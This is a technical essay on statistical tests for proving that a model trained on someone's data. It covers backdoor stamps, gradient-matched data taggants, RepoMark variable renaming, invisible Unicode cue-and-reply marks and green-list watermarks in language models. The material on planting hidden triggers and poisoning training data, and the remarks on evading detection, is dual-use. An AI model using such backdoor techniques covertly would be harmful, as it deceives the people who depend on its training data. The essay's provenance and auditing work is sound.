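Li and colleagues' stamped patterns produce a much stronger signal than the loss gap. In their image experiments, they stamp a line or a cross on 10% of the training images and change the label of each stamped image to one target label. Training on these images creates a backdoor, a hidden link between the pattern and the target label. The verifier takes 100 ordinary images from other classes and records the target label's probability with and without the stamp. A paired t-test checks whether the stamp raises this probability by more than 0.2. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images with a stamped line, the average rise was 0.98 and the p-value was about 10⁻⁸⁷. Clean models had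 p-values of about 1. When the verifier saw only labels, a different test still detected every backdoor, though the largest p-values were between 0.014 and 0.018.

The figure of 10⁻⁸⁷ rules out a clean model only if clean models have an average rise of at most 0.2, and Bouaziz and colleagues object that nobody has proved this. The clean models in the experiments had rises close to zero, but the owner chooses both the pattern and the label. If the photographer stamped a clump of reeds on pictures and chose "heron" as the target, a clean classifier might well show a large rise, because real herons often stand among reeds.

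*Data Isotopes for Data Provenance in DNNs* (Wenger, Li and colleagues, 2022) compares two marks instead of setting a margin. The method is for people who post their own photos but don't control the labels. The user blends a faint second image, the mark, into some photos, and the model learns to link the mark with whatever label the company gives those photos. The verifier later blends the real mark into 250 other images and an unused mark into copies of the same images. A paired t-test checks whether the real mark gives the label a higher average probability. The verifier repeats the comparison with new images to make the verdict more stable.

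The null hypothesis here is that both marks have the same average effect. This is almost never exactly true, even for a clean model, because two different images blended into a photo change a label's probability by different amounts. As with the loss gap, enough test images would make even a tiny difference significant, and in about half of all cases the difference would favour the accuser. The false-alarm rate for innocent companies would therefore approach 50%, and repeating the comparison on the same model would not lower it.

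Wenger and colleagues measured much lower rates. With one marked class, they found no false positives on three of four datasets and a rate of 0.4 on the fourth, a set of traffic signs. But they tested for false positives by swapping the two marks in a model that had trained on one of them. A false positive therefore required the unused mark to beat the one the model had learned, which is much harder than beating another unused mark. Chen and Pattabiraman (2024) also conclude in *Anonymity Unveiled* that the procedure was inconsistent and that the false-positive rate rises from 0% to more than 30% in a fair evaluation.

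### Where a guarantee can come from

A random draw would fix both tests. Suppose the photographer keeps the clump of reeds but draws the target label at random from 1,000 species. The verifier measures how much the reeds raise each label's probability and checks whether the drawn label rises most. However a clean classifier reacts to reeds, only one label can rise most, and the photographer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing it. With ten species the chance would be 1 in 10, so even a perfect result would miss the 5% threshold. For blended marks, the verifier could rank the real mark against 99 unused ones drawn in the same way, instead of comparing it with just one.

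The probability now comes from the owner's draw, which the owner fully controls, rather than from an assumption about the company's model. The ranking of the photographer's 1,000 possible marks worked the same way. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article and later ranks the model's loss on that number among its losses on other possible numbers.

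### Data taggants: random answers to random images

Bouaziz and colleagues apply this idea to image classifiers that return only their top few labels. The owner first creates secret keys, each made of an image of random pixels and a label drawn at random from all the classes. The owner then alters some of the training pictures so that a model trained on them will give each of these random images its key label. The random images never appear in the published dataset.

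To make the alterations, the owner trains a marker model on the original dataset and uses a technique called gradient matching. The gradient of the loss lists how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the model's weights, and a training step moves the weights in the opposite direction. If the key label is "heron", the owner takes a group of heron pictures and adjusts their pixels to make this cosine as large as possible:

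cos(∇ℓ(noise image, heron), Σ ∇ℓ(altered heron picture, heron))

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient, and the sum is over the group. When the cosine is high, a training step that lowers the loss on the altered herons also lowers the loss on the noise image labelled "heron". The altered pictures keep their correct labels, unlike stamped ones. The program averages each picture's gradient over several random crops and other augmentations, and an extra term penalises visible changes.

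The marks are less subtle than those of radioactive data. Each colour value can change by up to 16 levels out of 255, and the average signal-to-noise ratio was 27.9 decibels, compared with 42 for radioactive data. Most of the altered pictures look normal, but some show a faint pattern like film grain.

To test a suspect model, the verifier submits the noise images and counts the hits, meaning the keys whose label is among the model's top k answers. With C classes, a clean model has a probability of q = k/C of hitting each key. This holds even if the model gives the same ten answers to every noise image, because each key label is an independent random draw. For K keys, the probability of h or more hits is therefore the tail of a binomial distribution:

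p = Σ (K choose z) qᶻ (1 − q)ᴷ⁻ᶻ, summed from z = h to K

Suppose the photographer has 10 keys, the classifier has 1,000 classes and the service returns its top ten labels. Then q is 0.01, and a clean model would average one hit in every ten tests. One hit gives a p-value of 0.096, two give 0.004 and three give about 0.0001. The test takes ten queries, while training a student on the suspect's answers could take millions.

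### How many marked pictures do taggants need?

On ImageNet, marking 0.1% of the pictures (about 1,280) was enough under favourable conditions. The table shows the average number of hits among ten keys, counting the top ten answers. Both the marker and suspect models were DeIT-small, a type of vision transformer, and used the same augmentations. The comparison methods either blended the noise images into ordinary pictures at 20% strength or added copies of the noise images to the training set.

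| Marked pictures | Taggants | Blended noise | Copies of the keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (about 13) | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.01% (about 130) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.1% (about 1,280) | 8.75 | 5.5 | 10.0 |

Copies of the keys worked best, but anyone who looked through the dataset could spot and delete them. The taggants did not measurably reduce the models' accuracy, which averaged 64.2% with and without them.

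Bouaziz and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰ for the 8.75 hits, but this overstates the evidence. They trained four suspect models for each setting and combined the four p-values with Fisher's method, which requires independent results. All four models were tested on the same ten keys, so clean models that react similarly to noise would hit or miss together. A real verifier has only one suspect model, and nine hits out of ten on that model give a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁷, which is more than enough.

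The difference matters when the signal is weak. One hit in each of four models gives a combined p-value of 0.016, which looks like a detection, but each model alone has a p-value of 0.096.

Detection became much harder when the company's training differed from the owner's. When the marker model used simple augmentations and the suspect used a stronger set, the average number of hits fell from 8.75 to 3.25. With the roles reversed, the average was 1.5. The next table shows the results when the model designs differed too. In every case in the table, 0.1% of the pictures carried marks and the suspect used the stronger augmentations.

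| Suspect model | Hits with a DeIT-tiny marker model | Hits with a ResNet-18 marker model |
|---|---|---|
| DeIT-medium | 5.25 | 1.0 |
| DeIT-small | 3.75 | 1.0 |
| DeIT-tiny | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-34 | 1.0 | 5.25 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.0 | 5.5 |

Within a family of designs, the test usually worked, although a small transformer and a large ResNet were harder to detect. Across families, a typical suspect model hit only one key, which isn't significant at the 5% level. An average of one hit is still ten times what chance would give, but the hits may not come from the marks. One of the ten key labels may be a label that most classifiers give to noise, and then every model would hit that key. Testing a few clean models would show whether this is the case, but the paper gives no key results for them.

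All these suspect models were trained only on ImageNet. Bouaziz and colleagues leave open how well the method works when a company uses only part of the marked dataset or mixes it with other datasets, as a company collecting bird pictures from many sites would.

### Does keeping the ten best keys break the guarantee?

For their experiments, Bouaziz and colleagues created 20 keys, made alterations for each and kept the ten with the best gradient match, rather than using ten freshly drawn keys. They chose the ten before training any suspect, so they couldn't have picked keys to suit a suspect's answers.

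Even so, the binomial formula no longer holds exactly. The gradient match depends on the marker model's response to the noise image and its label. If good matches are more common for labels the marker model already tends to predict, the ten surviving labels are no longer random with respect to the noise images. A clean suspect model trained on similar pictures may tend to predict the same labels, so it could hit the surviving keys more than 1% of the time.

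The verifier can restore the guarantee by calculating the p-value as if the hits had come from all 20 original keys. This works because the labels of those 20 were all random, and the ten surviving keys can't contain more hits than the full set. Three hits then give a p-value of 0.001 instead of 0.0001, and two give 0.017 instead of 0.004. Nine hits still give about 10⁻¹³. The correction is valid however the owner chose the ten, as long as there were only 20 keys to begin with.

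### Publishing one of many versions

Another way to randomise is to prepare several equivalent versions of a sample and publish one at random. Huang, Gong and Reiter's general framework uses two versions. If a model never trained on the published versions, its loss should be lower on the published version in about half of the pairs, and the number of such pairs follows the same distribution as heads in fair coin flips. With 30 pairs, a lower loss on the published version in 20 of them is enough for a detection at the 5% level.

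*RepoMark* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends this to 100 versions for owners of computer code. A project's code repository often contains only a few dozen files, so each mark has to provide as much evidence as possible. The marks are variable names. In one example, the variable "task" becomes "thread" wherever it occurs, and the program works as before.

The alternatives need to be about as plausible as the original name. To find them, the owner uses a separate language model for code to rank all possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) at the point where the variable first appears. The owner picks a variable whose name ranks 500th or lower, takes the 100 names ranked closest to it and draws one at random. At most one variable per 100 lines gets a new name, or about three per file.

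The verifier later ranks the 100 names by the suspect model's loss at the same point, with rank 1 for the lowest loss. If the model never trained on the marked code, the mark is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, even if the model gives some names lower loss than others. The verifier adds up the ranks of all the marks and compares the sum with its exact distribution under the null hypothesis. For example, a repository with ten files might have 30 marks. Their average rank by chance would be 50.5, with a standard deviation of about 5.3, so detection at the 5% level requires an average of about 42 or lower.

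Ranks among 100 names contain more information than wins against one alternative. If the published name ranks 20th, it would beat a randomly chosen alternative about 81% of the time, but a single win wouldn't show by how much. In tests on Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small open code model, the gain was large:

| Guaranteed false-alarm rate | Repositories detected with 2 versions | Repositories detected with 100 versions |
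|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.4% | 84.9% |
| 5% | 53.8% | 92.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the first 20 versions. The test also did better on repositories with more files, detecting 74% of those with ten files and all of those with 50 or more at the 5% level. On the same data, the best membership-inference method detected 19%, and Qu and colleagues could set its threshold only because they knew which repositories the model had trained on. Chen and Pattabiraman likewise found that, for images, the two-version test weakened considerably when at most 0.1% of the training data carried marks.

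The guarantee is unusually robust for code. The new names belong to local variables, which other files don't use, so publishing them is unlikely to influence anyone else's code. A model trained on an older, unmarked release wouldn't cause extra false alarms, because that release contains no information about the draw.

The main drawback is that the verifier needs the suspect model's scores for 100 particular tokens, including many that it ranks as unlikely. Commercial services rarely disclose these scores, but Qu and colleagues suggest that a court could order a company to provide them.

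### Invisible cues and replies

*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that uses only the text a chatbot returns. The method hides marks in documents using invisible Unicode characters, so a poem or news article looks the same as before. Each mark consists of a cue of 20 invisible characters and a reply of 12, drawn from an alphabet of 121.

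The owner divides each document into alternating chunks. One chunk contains most of the cue, repeated between the words, and the next contains the end of the cue followed by the reply. To test a model, the verifier submits a cue chunk and the next chunk up to the reply. A model that has learned the mark may continue with the reply. The reply is one of about 10²⁵ possible 12-character sequences, so a model that hasn't learned the mark is extremely unlikely to produce it by chance.

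The formal guarantee comes from a ranking, not from that estimate. A trusted third party issues K candidate marks, and the owner draws one at random and leaves the rest unused. The verifier inserts each candidate into the same documents, runs the same test and ranks the candidates by the number of replies. By the usual ranking bound, requiring the owner's mark to rank first among 100 candidates keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 1%.

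The researchers tested the method on two open language models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and three kinds of text (blogs, poems and news). They fine-tuned each model, meaning they trained it further on a specialised collection, usually of 1,000 documents with 40 marked. With five marks for each of the six combinations of model and text, the test detected 29 of 30, the 96.7% detection rate that the paper reports. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 83%. The unused marks never produced a reply in more than 100,000 attempts.

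The number of marked documents mattered more than their share of the training data. For Mistral on news, 3.9% of prompts produced the reply with 30 marked documents, 30% with 40 and 77% with 50. Adding unmarked documents did not consistently weaken the mark, even when the marked share fell to 0.25%. Fifty owners could mark documents in the same collection without interfering with one another.

These results cover only fine-tuning with adapters, small sets of added weights that the company trains while leaving the original model unchanged. The much larger initial training of a language model may dilute the marks. Six public data-cleaning pipelines left the marks intact, but a company that knows about the marks can delete all the invisible characters with a simple filter. That would hide the company's use of the documents without raising the false-alarm rate.

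### What the guarantee costs

The owner has to mark the data before publishing it and fix the random draw in a way that others can check. Otherwise, the photographer could send ten noise images to an innocent company's classifier, present the answers as secret keys and get ten hits out of ten. To prevent this, the owner can deposit the keys with a third party or publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code that hides the keys but later proves that nobody has changed them. Li, Eichler and colleagues record such a commitment when the third party assigns the marks. Without a commitment, an owner could wait to see which of the 100 candidates came first and claim to have published that one.

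The drawn keys also have to stay secret, because a company that knows them can train its classifier to give other answers. Someone who copies a mark into unrelated documents can make an innocent company appear guilty, and the cue-and-reply method doesn't protect against this. Each test reveals the keys to the company, and noise images are especially easy to recognise as a test because ordinary customers wouldn't submit them to a bird classifier.

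Methods without a guarantee can work with less marked data. Chen and Pattabiraman add visible patterns to a user's photos and test whether the suspect model has memorised them. With 0.005% to 0.1% of the training set marked, they report detecting essentially all the marked sets at a measured false-positive rate of zero. But the verifier sets the threshold using other images known to be outside the training data, so the rate measured on those images does not bound the rate for the company's model.

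When a test guarantees a low false-alarm rate, the number of keys or versions limits how strong the evidence can be. Ten keys are enough if the model hits nine of them, but not if it hits only one. If the photographer had 100 keys and the classifier still hit a tenth of them, the p-value would fall from 0.096 to about 10⁻⁷. But 100 keys would require marking about 12,800 pictures at the rate used on ImageNet (roughly 128 per key), which is 1% of the dataset instead of 0.1%.

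## How much does each level of access add for language models?

A verifier who can see a language model's next-token scores needs about half as much marked data as one who sees only its generated text. Knowing which text the company may have used helps even more. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) measured both effects by testing one kind of mark at two levels of access and two levels of knowledge. The tests for cue-and-reply marks and RepoMark each used only one level of access.

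### A secret list of favoured tokens

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, and a program turns the logits into probabilities and draws the next token. To add the mark, the program changes the logits before each draw. It combines a secret key with the last few tokens, called the window, and uses the result to select part of the vocabulary, called the green list. It then adds a fixed boost to the logit of every green token. Each window has its own list, unrelated to the others.

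Sander and colleagues used a window of two tokens, a green list containing a quarter of the vocabulary and a boost of 3. The boost multiplies the odds of a green token against any token outside the list by about 20. If green tokens together had 25% of the probability before the boost, they have 87% after it. But a token outside the list that had 99% still has at least 83%, so the mark mainly affects choices between several plausible words.

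Engineers designed such marks to identify AI-written text. Anyone with the key can work out the lists and count the green tokens, which should make up about a quarter of an unmarked text. About 100 tokens of marked text were enough for a p-value of 10⁻⁶.

Green tokens follow their windows unusually often in marked text, so a new model trained on it becomes slightly more likely to produce them after those windows. This effect doesn't spread to windows absent from the marked text, because their green lists are unrelated. The trace is therefore scattered over many short word sequences, and most of the new model's output contains little of it.

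The owner of existing text can add the mark by having a language model rephrase it. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) found in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* that this works well for books and encyclopedia articles, though it makes the wording somewhat worse. In their version of *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge's pun about "more of gravy than of grave" became a remark about gristle and flesh. Code was much harder to mark, because few rewordings leave a program working.

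### Four combinations of access and knowledge

Sander and colleagues imagined a company that suspects a competitor of training on its chatbot's answers. They had Llama-2-chat-7B write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens, with and without the mark. They then fine-tuned Llama-1-7B, an older open model, on six mixtures of this data, with the marked share ranging from 0% to 100%.

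Access is "open" if the verifier can submit any text and see the resulting logits, and "closed" if it sees only generated text. Tests with either kind of access are output tests, because they don't inspect the weights. In the known-text setting, the verifier has the marked text that the competitor trained on. In the unknown-text setting, the verifier has only other marked text from the same chatbot.

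| Access | Known training text | Unknown training text |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | p below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% marked | p below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked |
| Generated text only | p below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked | p below 10⁻⁵ with about 10% marked |

Knowing the text helped more than seeing the logits. A verifier that knew the text but had no logits got stronger evidence with 1% of the data marked than a verifier that had logits but didn't know the text got with 5% marked. The first verifier also scored fewer tokens, about 75,000 compared with 225,000.

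A chatbot's owner may also know only partly what the competitor trained on, because the owner's records may include many answers that the competitor never used. With access to logits and 5% of the training data marked, the average logarithm of the p-value was −5.8 when only 0.1% of the recorded text had been used in training, −16 when 5% had been used, and below −30 when 10% had been used.

The owner of a chatbot may not need a mark if they have both logits and known text, because membership inference also gave p-values around 10⁻³⁰ in that setting. Membership inference needs comparable text that the suspect model was not trained on. The photographer has no such material, but the chatbot's owner can generate any amount of it. Membership inference stopped working when less than about 2% of the recorded text had been used, whereas the marks still gave evidence.

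These results are averages over different test texts, with one trained model for each mixture, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the competitor trained again. Some runs were much weaker than the average. With generated text, unknown training text and 10% marked, the average logarithm of the p-value was −5.2, but the weakest of ten runs gave a p-value of 0.004.

The trace is stronger when the model fits its training data more closely. When all the data was marked and the verifier scored 10,000 predictions, the logarithm was −32.4 after ordinary fine-tuning, but only −11.0 when the company trained a small set of added weights. In a model with 10% marked data, a second round of fine-tuning on unmarked human-written text changed the logarithm from −15 to −8, which weakened the evidence but did not remove it.

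### Reading mode

A verifier with access to logits can use what Sander and colleagues call reading mode, in which the suspect model processes marked text without generating any. At each position, the verifier records the token with the highest logit, which may differ from the actual next token, and checks whether it is on the green list determined by the two preceding tokens of the text. Under the null hypothesis, the number of hits among N predictions follows a binomial distribution with a 25% chance of a hit per prediction.

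The test can detect even a very weak preference. With 225,000 predictions, the share of green tokens has a standard deviation of only 0.09 percentage points under the null hypothesis, so a share of 25.4% instead of the expected 25% is enough for a p-value of 10⁻⁵.

Without logits, the verifier has to prompt the model and score its answers. Most windows in those answers never occurred in the marked text, so they add noise. Sander and colleagues therefore score a token only if its window occurs in marked text the verifier holds. With known text and 1% marked, this filter improved the logarithm from −8 to −12 after 75,000 tokens. For the main results, they generated about 1.5 million tokens and scored 600,000 of those tokens. Generating that much text takes on the order of 10,000 queries.

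Reading mode is more efficient even with equal numbers of tokens. When the training text was unknown and 10% of it was marked, the average logarithm with 250,000 tokens was −12 in reading mode and −3 for generated text. Every window in reading mode comes from marked text, and the words before it resemble those the model saw in training.

The test uses only the top prediction at each position, so it doesn't need the full logits. A service that returned the most likely token after any text would be enough, although the verifier would need one query per token. The verifier also has to know how the suspect model splits text into tokens. If the suspect model splits text differently from the model that wrote the marks, the verifier can score fewer predictions.

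### Clean models can echo the mark

Since a shift of 0.4 percentage points counts as strong evidence, a small bias in a clean model could lead to a confident false accusation. Marked text can cause such a bias, much as marked images can when they are used for alignment in the parameter test.

Suppose a marked text contains "the grey heron waits" and a later sentence begins with "the grey heron". Almost any language model will predict "waits" next, because it copies patterns from earlier in the text. That word is probably green, since the mark favoured green words when the first sentence was written. A clean model would therefore score a hit just by copying.

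Sander and colleagues use two de-duplication rules to prevent this:

1. Score each combination of a window and a predicted token only once. Repeats always get the same score, so counting them as separate evidence would exaggerate the result.
2. Skip any token whose window has already appeared in the text the model can see. In reading mode this means the earlier part of the same text, and for generated answers it means the marked prompt.

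The first rule was already standard for detecting AI-written text, but it was not enough here. A valid test should give a clean model an average p-value of 0.5. With the first rule alone, the average was 0.053 in reading mode and below 10⁻³⁰ for generated text, where answers often repeat the wording of the question. With both rules, the averages rose to 0.46 and 0.42. The remaining differences from 0.5 are small enough to be chance, but the researchers tested only one clean model, with varied keys and texts.

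Two problems can remain after de-duplication. First, the formula is exact only on average over all possible keys, and a particular key may happen to put common word sequences on its green lists. In an example from Fernandez and colleagues, this raises the green share of ordinary language from 50% to 50.5%, which alone would give a p-value of about one in a million over 225,000 tokens. They tried 50 keys for each set-up and kept the one whose p-values on unmarked texts were spread most evenly.

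The second problem is that some marking methods favour text that a clean model, one never trained on the marked text, would predict anyway. WaterMax writes several unmarked drafts of each passage and keeps the one with the most green tokens. This selects wordings in which the most natural next token is green, so another model with similar token probabilities will predict green tokens too. In a test on about 100,000 tokens of rephrased Dickens, the p-value for a clean model was 10⁻⁶ with WaterMax and 0.93 with the ordinary green-list mark.

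A ranking, like the one with decoy carriers, would avoid both problems. The owner could rephrase the same originals under 100 random keys and publish one version, chosen at random. Later, the owner could run reading mode on all 100 versions, each with its own key, and rank the results.

### Does the trace survive pretraining?

Fine-tuning favours the verifier because the marked text can be a large share of a small dataset, whereas in pretraining a model learns from billions or trillions of tokens. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) tested reading mode in pretraining to detect leaked benchmarks, the sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. Training on these questions inflates a model's score.

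They had a language model rephrase the questions of three benchmarks, with a boost of 4 for tokens on the green list, which held half the vocabulary. They then trained models with a billion weights from scratch on 10 billion tokens, replacing 4, 8 or 16 of the 10,000 training batches with benchmark questions and answers. The table gives the logarithm of the p-value and the rise in benchmark score in percentage points.

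| Benchmark batches | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU (5,000 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| 4 | −3.0 (+4.3) | −1.2 (+3.1) | −5.7 (+5.1) |
| 8 | −5.5 (+9.5) | −4.5 (+9.9) | below −12 (+10.2) |
| 16 | below −12 (+18.2) | below −12 (+24.9) | below −12 (+23.5) |

The evidence was strong whenever the leak raised a score by about ten points. With smaller rises, it was still strong for two of the benchmarks, but the p-value was 0.06 for ARC-Challenge, the benchmark with the fewest tokens. Smaller models learned less from the same number of leaked batches, and their scores also rose less. When three models of different sizes had each gained about six points on MMLU, all had p-values around 10⁻⁵. The evidence therefore seems to get stronger as the leak inflates scores more.

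Sander and colleagues (2025) describe reading mode as white-box, but it needs only the model's predicted tokens. They note that a model's owner could run the test without sharing the weights. A company could defeat the test by rephrasing the questions or by training the model to predict only the answers.

A weaker mark may not be detectable after pretraining. *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) used a boost of 2 and inserted each question four times into 2 billion tokens of training text. Reading mode did not detect the leak, but the paper's own test gave low p-values. For that test, the owner publishes one rephrased version of the benchmark and keeps several others private. The verifier then uses a paired t-test to check whether the published version has lower perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model, than the private ones.

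That result is less convincing than it looks, because the t-test assumes a clean model's average difference is zero, and it need not be. The test would have the same flaw if applied to the loss gap. When Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang ran it on clean models with random keys, its false-alarm rate on MMLU reached 15.8% at a nominal 5%. The original procedure also trims extreme values, which biased the test further towards false alarms.

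The smallest p-values come from a case that strongly favours the verifier. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) had a 14-billion-weight model write solutions to mathematics problems and fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight model on about 2,000 to 2,400 of them. All the solutions were marked, and the verifier had every one. Reading mode gave a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁸⁴. Counting positions more heavily where several next tokens were plausible lowered it to 4 × 10⁻¹¹⁰.

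These marks used no boost. TextSeal replaces the random numbers used to pick each token with numbers computed from the key, so any single token keeps its original probability on average. Two similar marks, including SynthID, which Google uses in Gemini, also left strong traces. Training on marked solutions improved the smaller model's mathematics about as much as training on unmarked ones did.

### Word pairs: a mark for generated text

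Commercial chatbots usually don't give verifiers the next-token predictions needed for reading mode. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) presents a mark designed for a verifier who sees only generated text. The mark makes certain pairs of words appear together more often than usual.

The owner lists the 50th to 500th most frequent words in the dataset and draws 250 random pairs of them as the key. An ordinary chatbot, GPT-5 in the experiments, then edits each sample in three rounds. If a question contains one word of a pair, the chatbot tries to add the other word or remove the first without changing the meaning. For example, it added "people" and "planet" to a question about protecting animal habitats. In the first round, it inserted about one word and removed about two per question.

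The verifier asks the suspect model 20,000 times to write a quiz question. For every possible word pair, the verifier calculates the correlation between the two words' appearances in the outputs and subtracts the same correlation in the original dataset. A pair counts as raised if the difference is at least 0.03. The test then checks whether raised pairs are more common among the 250 key pairs than among the rest.

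Suppose K of the N possible pairs are raised, and x of these are among the d key pairs. The p-value is

p = P(Z ≥ x), where Z follows a hypergeometric distribution with parameters N, K and d

This is the distribution of the number of red balls in a random draw of d balls from a bag of N, of which K are red. If 10% of about 100,000 possible pairs are raised, about 25 of the 250 key pairs would be raised by chance. If 38 were raised, the p-value would be about 0.006.

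As with data taggants and RepoMark, the guarantee comes from the owner's random draw, so it holds even if the answers resemble one another or the model has unusual output patterns. The prompt contains no marked text that a clean model could copy. In a test with 1,000 random keys on two clean models, the false-alarm rate generally stayed at or below the nominal level.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 1,000 marked questions from each of three benchmarks, using five keys for each combination of model and benchmark. The median p-value was below 0.01 in all 12 combinations, and the test detected 58 of the 60 fine-tuned models at the 5% level. A search for green-list marks in generated text detected only 10 of the 60.

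The next table shows median p-values for ARC-Challenge, one of the benchmarks. For the last two columns, the researchers mixed the marked questions with abstracts of research papers, which lowered the marked share of tokens to 3.3% or 0.7%.

| Suspect model | Green list, reading mode | Green list, generated text | Word pairs, generated text | Word pairs, 3.3% marked | Word pairs, 0.7% marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
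| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.008 | 0.044 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.41 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 | 0.014 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.032 | 0.53 | 0.00004 | 0.009 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0001 | 0.39 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0004 | 0.048 |

For the green-list mark, access made a large difference. On Llama-3-8B, generated text gave no evidence, while reading mode gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁸. But word pairs, a mark designed for generated text, gave stronger evidence than reading mode in nine of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Llama-3-8B was the exception on all three benchmarks.

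The comparison puts the green-list mark at a disadvantage, because its boost was only 1, compared with 3 and 4 in the experiments by Sander and colleagues. A stronger boost might have reversed some of the results, but it would have harmed the wording further. Even at a boost of 1, the green-list mark preserved the text less well than the word-pair edits did. A language model used as a judge classified the correct answer as unchanged in 96% of the MMLU questions with word-pair edits, compared with 82% of those with the green-list mark.

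The results for low marked fractions may also be optimistic. The added text was paper abstracts, while the verifier asked for quiz questions, so the answers probably drew mainly on the marked part of the training data. A company that mixed the benchmark with thousands of other quiz questions could dilute the signal much more. Huang and colleagues did not test pretraining.

### Tests that read the weights

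All these tests use a language model's outputs. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes several tests that use the weights directly, but these identify models, not training data. One of them, HuRef, calculates quantities that stay the same when someone reorders a model's internal units, so a verifier can recognise a disguised copy.

The parameter test for radioactive data would be hard to adapt to green lists. The test relies on each class having one fixed carrier. A green list changes with every window, so the verifier has no single direction to look for in the last layer. To find which token the model predicts after a given window, the verifier has to run the model on that window, as in reading mode.

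A mark with one fixed green list might leave a more direct trace in the weights, because it would favour the same tokens throughout the dataset. But in a comparison on ARC-Easy with 16 leaked batches, a fixed list gave a reading-mode logarithm of −6, against −39 for lists based on two preceding tokens. With the fixed list, de-duplication left only about 5,000 predictions to score, instead of 47,000. Fernandez and colleagues also found that fixed lists violated the test's statistical assumptions and often produced garbled text.

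## Do parameters hold more evidence about training data than outputs?

A model's parameters hold at least as much evidence about its training data as its outputs do, because a verifier with the weights can also run every output test. Whether they hold more depends on how training works. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, prove that under one assumption, the best test for a single sample needs only the model's losses. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, reply that ordinary training violates this assumption and that the best test also needs the weights. Both papers study unmarked samples, but the 2019 reasoning also applies to marks and explains what the loss gap measures.

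### When the loss is enough

Training is partly random. A network usually starts from random weights and sees the images in a random order, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. Sablayrolles and colleagues assume that the probability of ending with the weights θ falls exponentially with the total training loss:

P(θ) ∝ exp(−(1/T) Σ mᵢ ℓ(θ, zᵢ))

Here zᵢ is a labelled image, ℓ(θ, zᵢ) is the loss of a model with weights θ on that image, and mᵢ is 1 if the image was in the training data and 0 if it wasn't. The temperature T sets how random the trained weights are. When T is close to zero, training almost always ends at the weights with the lowest total loss. When T is 1, weights with a total loss 2 units higher are about 7.4 (e²) times less likely than those with the lowest.

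Suppose a verifier wants to know whether the image z₁ was in the training data, and already knows the rest of that data. Adding z₁ multiplies the right-hand side by exp(−ℓ(θ, z₁)/T). Probabilities must still add up to 1, so this factor has to be divided by its average over all the models that training without z₁ could produce. Taking logarithms gives

ln [P(θ | with z₁) / P(θ | without z₁)] = (τ − ℓ(θ, z₁)) / T

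where τ = −T ln(average of exp(−ℓ(t, z₁)/T) over models t trained without z₁).

The calibration term τ is roughly the average loss that z₁ would have in models that never trained on it, weighted toward the lower losses. A loss below τ is evidence that the model trained on z₁. To get a probability, the verifier adds the logarithm of the prior odds and converts the result from log-odds.

The suspect model has a loss of 0.33 on the heron photo. Suppose half of the models trained without the photo also have a loss of 0.33 on it, and the other half have a loss of 1. With T = 0.5, τ is 0.56 and the log-ratio is 0.46. The suspect's weights are then about 1.6 times as likely if it trained on the photo as if it didn't, which raises a prior probability of 50% to 61%. If every model trained without the photo had a loss of 0.33, τ would also be 0.33, and the low loss would not be evidence that the suspect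 trained on it.

A verifier who doesn't know the rest of the training data has to average over the possibilities. This average also depends on the suspect model only through its losses, so the weights add no further evidence.

The cutoff τ is hard to determine because it depends on models the verifier doesn't have. The suspect's outputs are therefore enough only if the verifier also has a good knowledge of how the company trains and on what kind of data. Verifiers usually train reference models as a substitute. Sablayrolles and colleagues used 30 of them to estimate a separate cutoff for each CIFAR-10 image. This identified training images with 77.6% accuracy, barely better than the 77.1% from a single cutoff for all images.

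In one of their experiments, a test on the weights identified training images more accurately than a test on the loss. They trained a simple linear classifier to tell trucks from boats and compared its weights with those of a classifier trained on other images. They then checked whether the weights differed in the direction that training on the tested image would have pushed them. In the smallest version, with 400 images, this test was 57.0% accurate, compared with 54.4% for a cutoff on the loss. With 6,000 images, the accuracies were 51.8% and 51.0%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the loss test used the same cutoff for every image and so wasn't the best possible output test. The weight test doesn't work on neural networks, since two networks can store the same features in a different order.

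### What the theorem implies for the loss gap

The same assumption can be applied to a marked dataset. Suppose the company trained either on n marked pictures or on their originals, and the rest of its data was the same in both cases. The losses on the rest cancel out of the ratio, which leaves

ln [P(θ | marked) / P(θ | originals)] = (1/T) Σ [ℓ(θ, xᵢ) − ℓ(θ, x̃ᵢ)] + C = n × gap / T + C

The evidence is the summed loss gap divided by the temperature, plus a constant C. C comes from making each set of probabilities add up to 1, and it doesn't depend on the suspect model.

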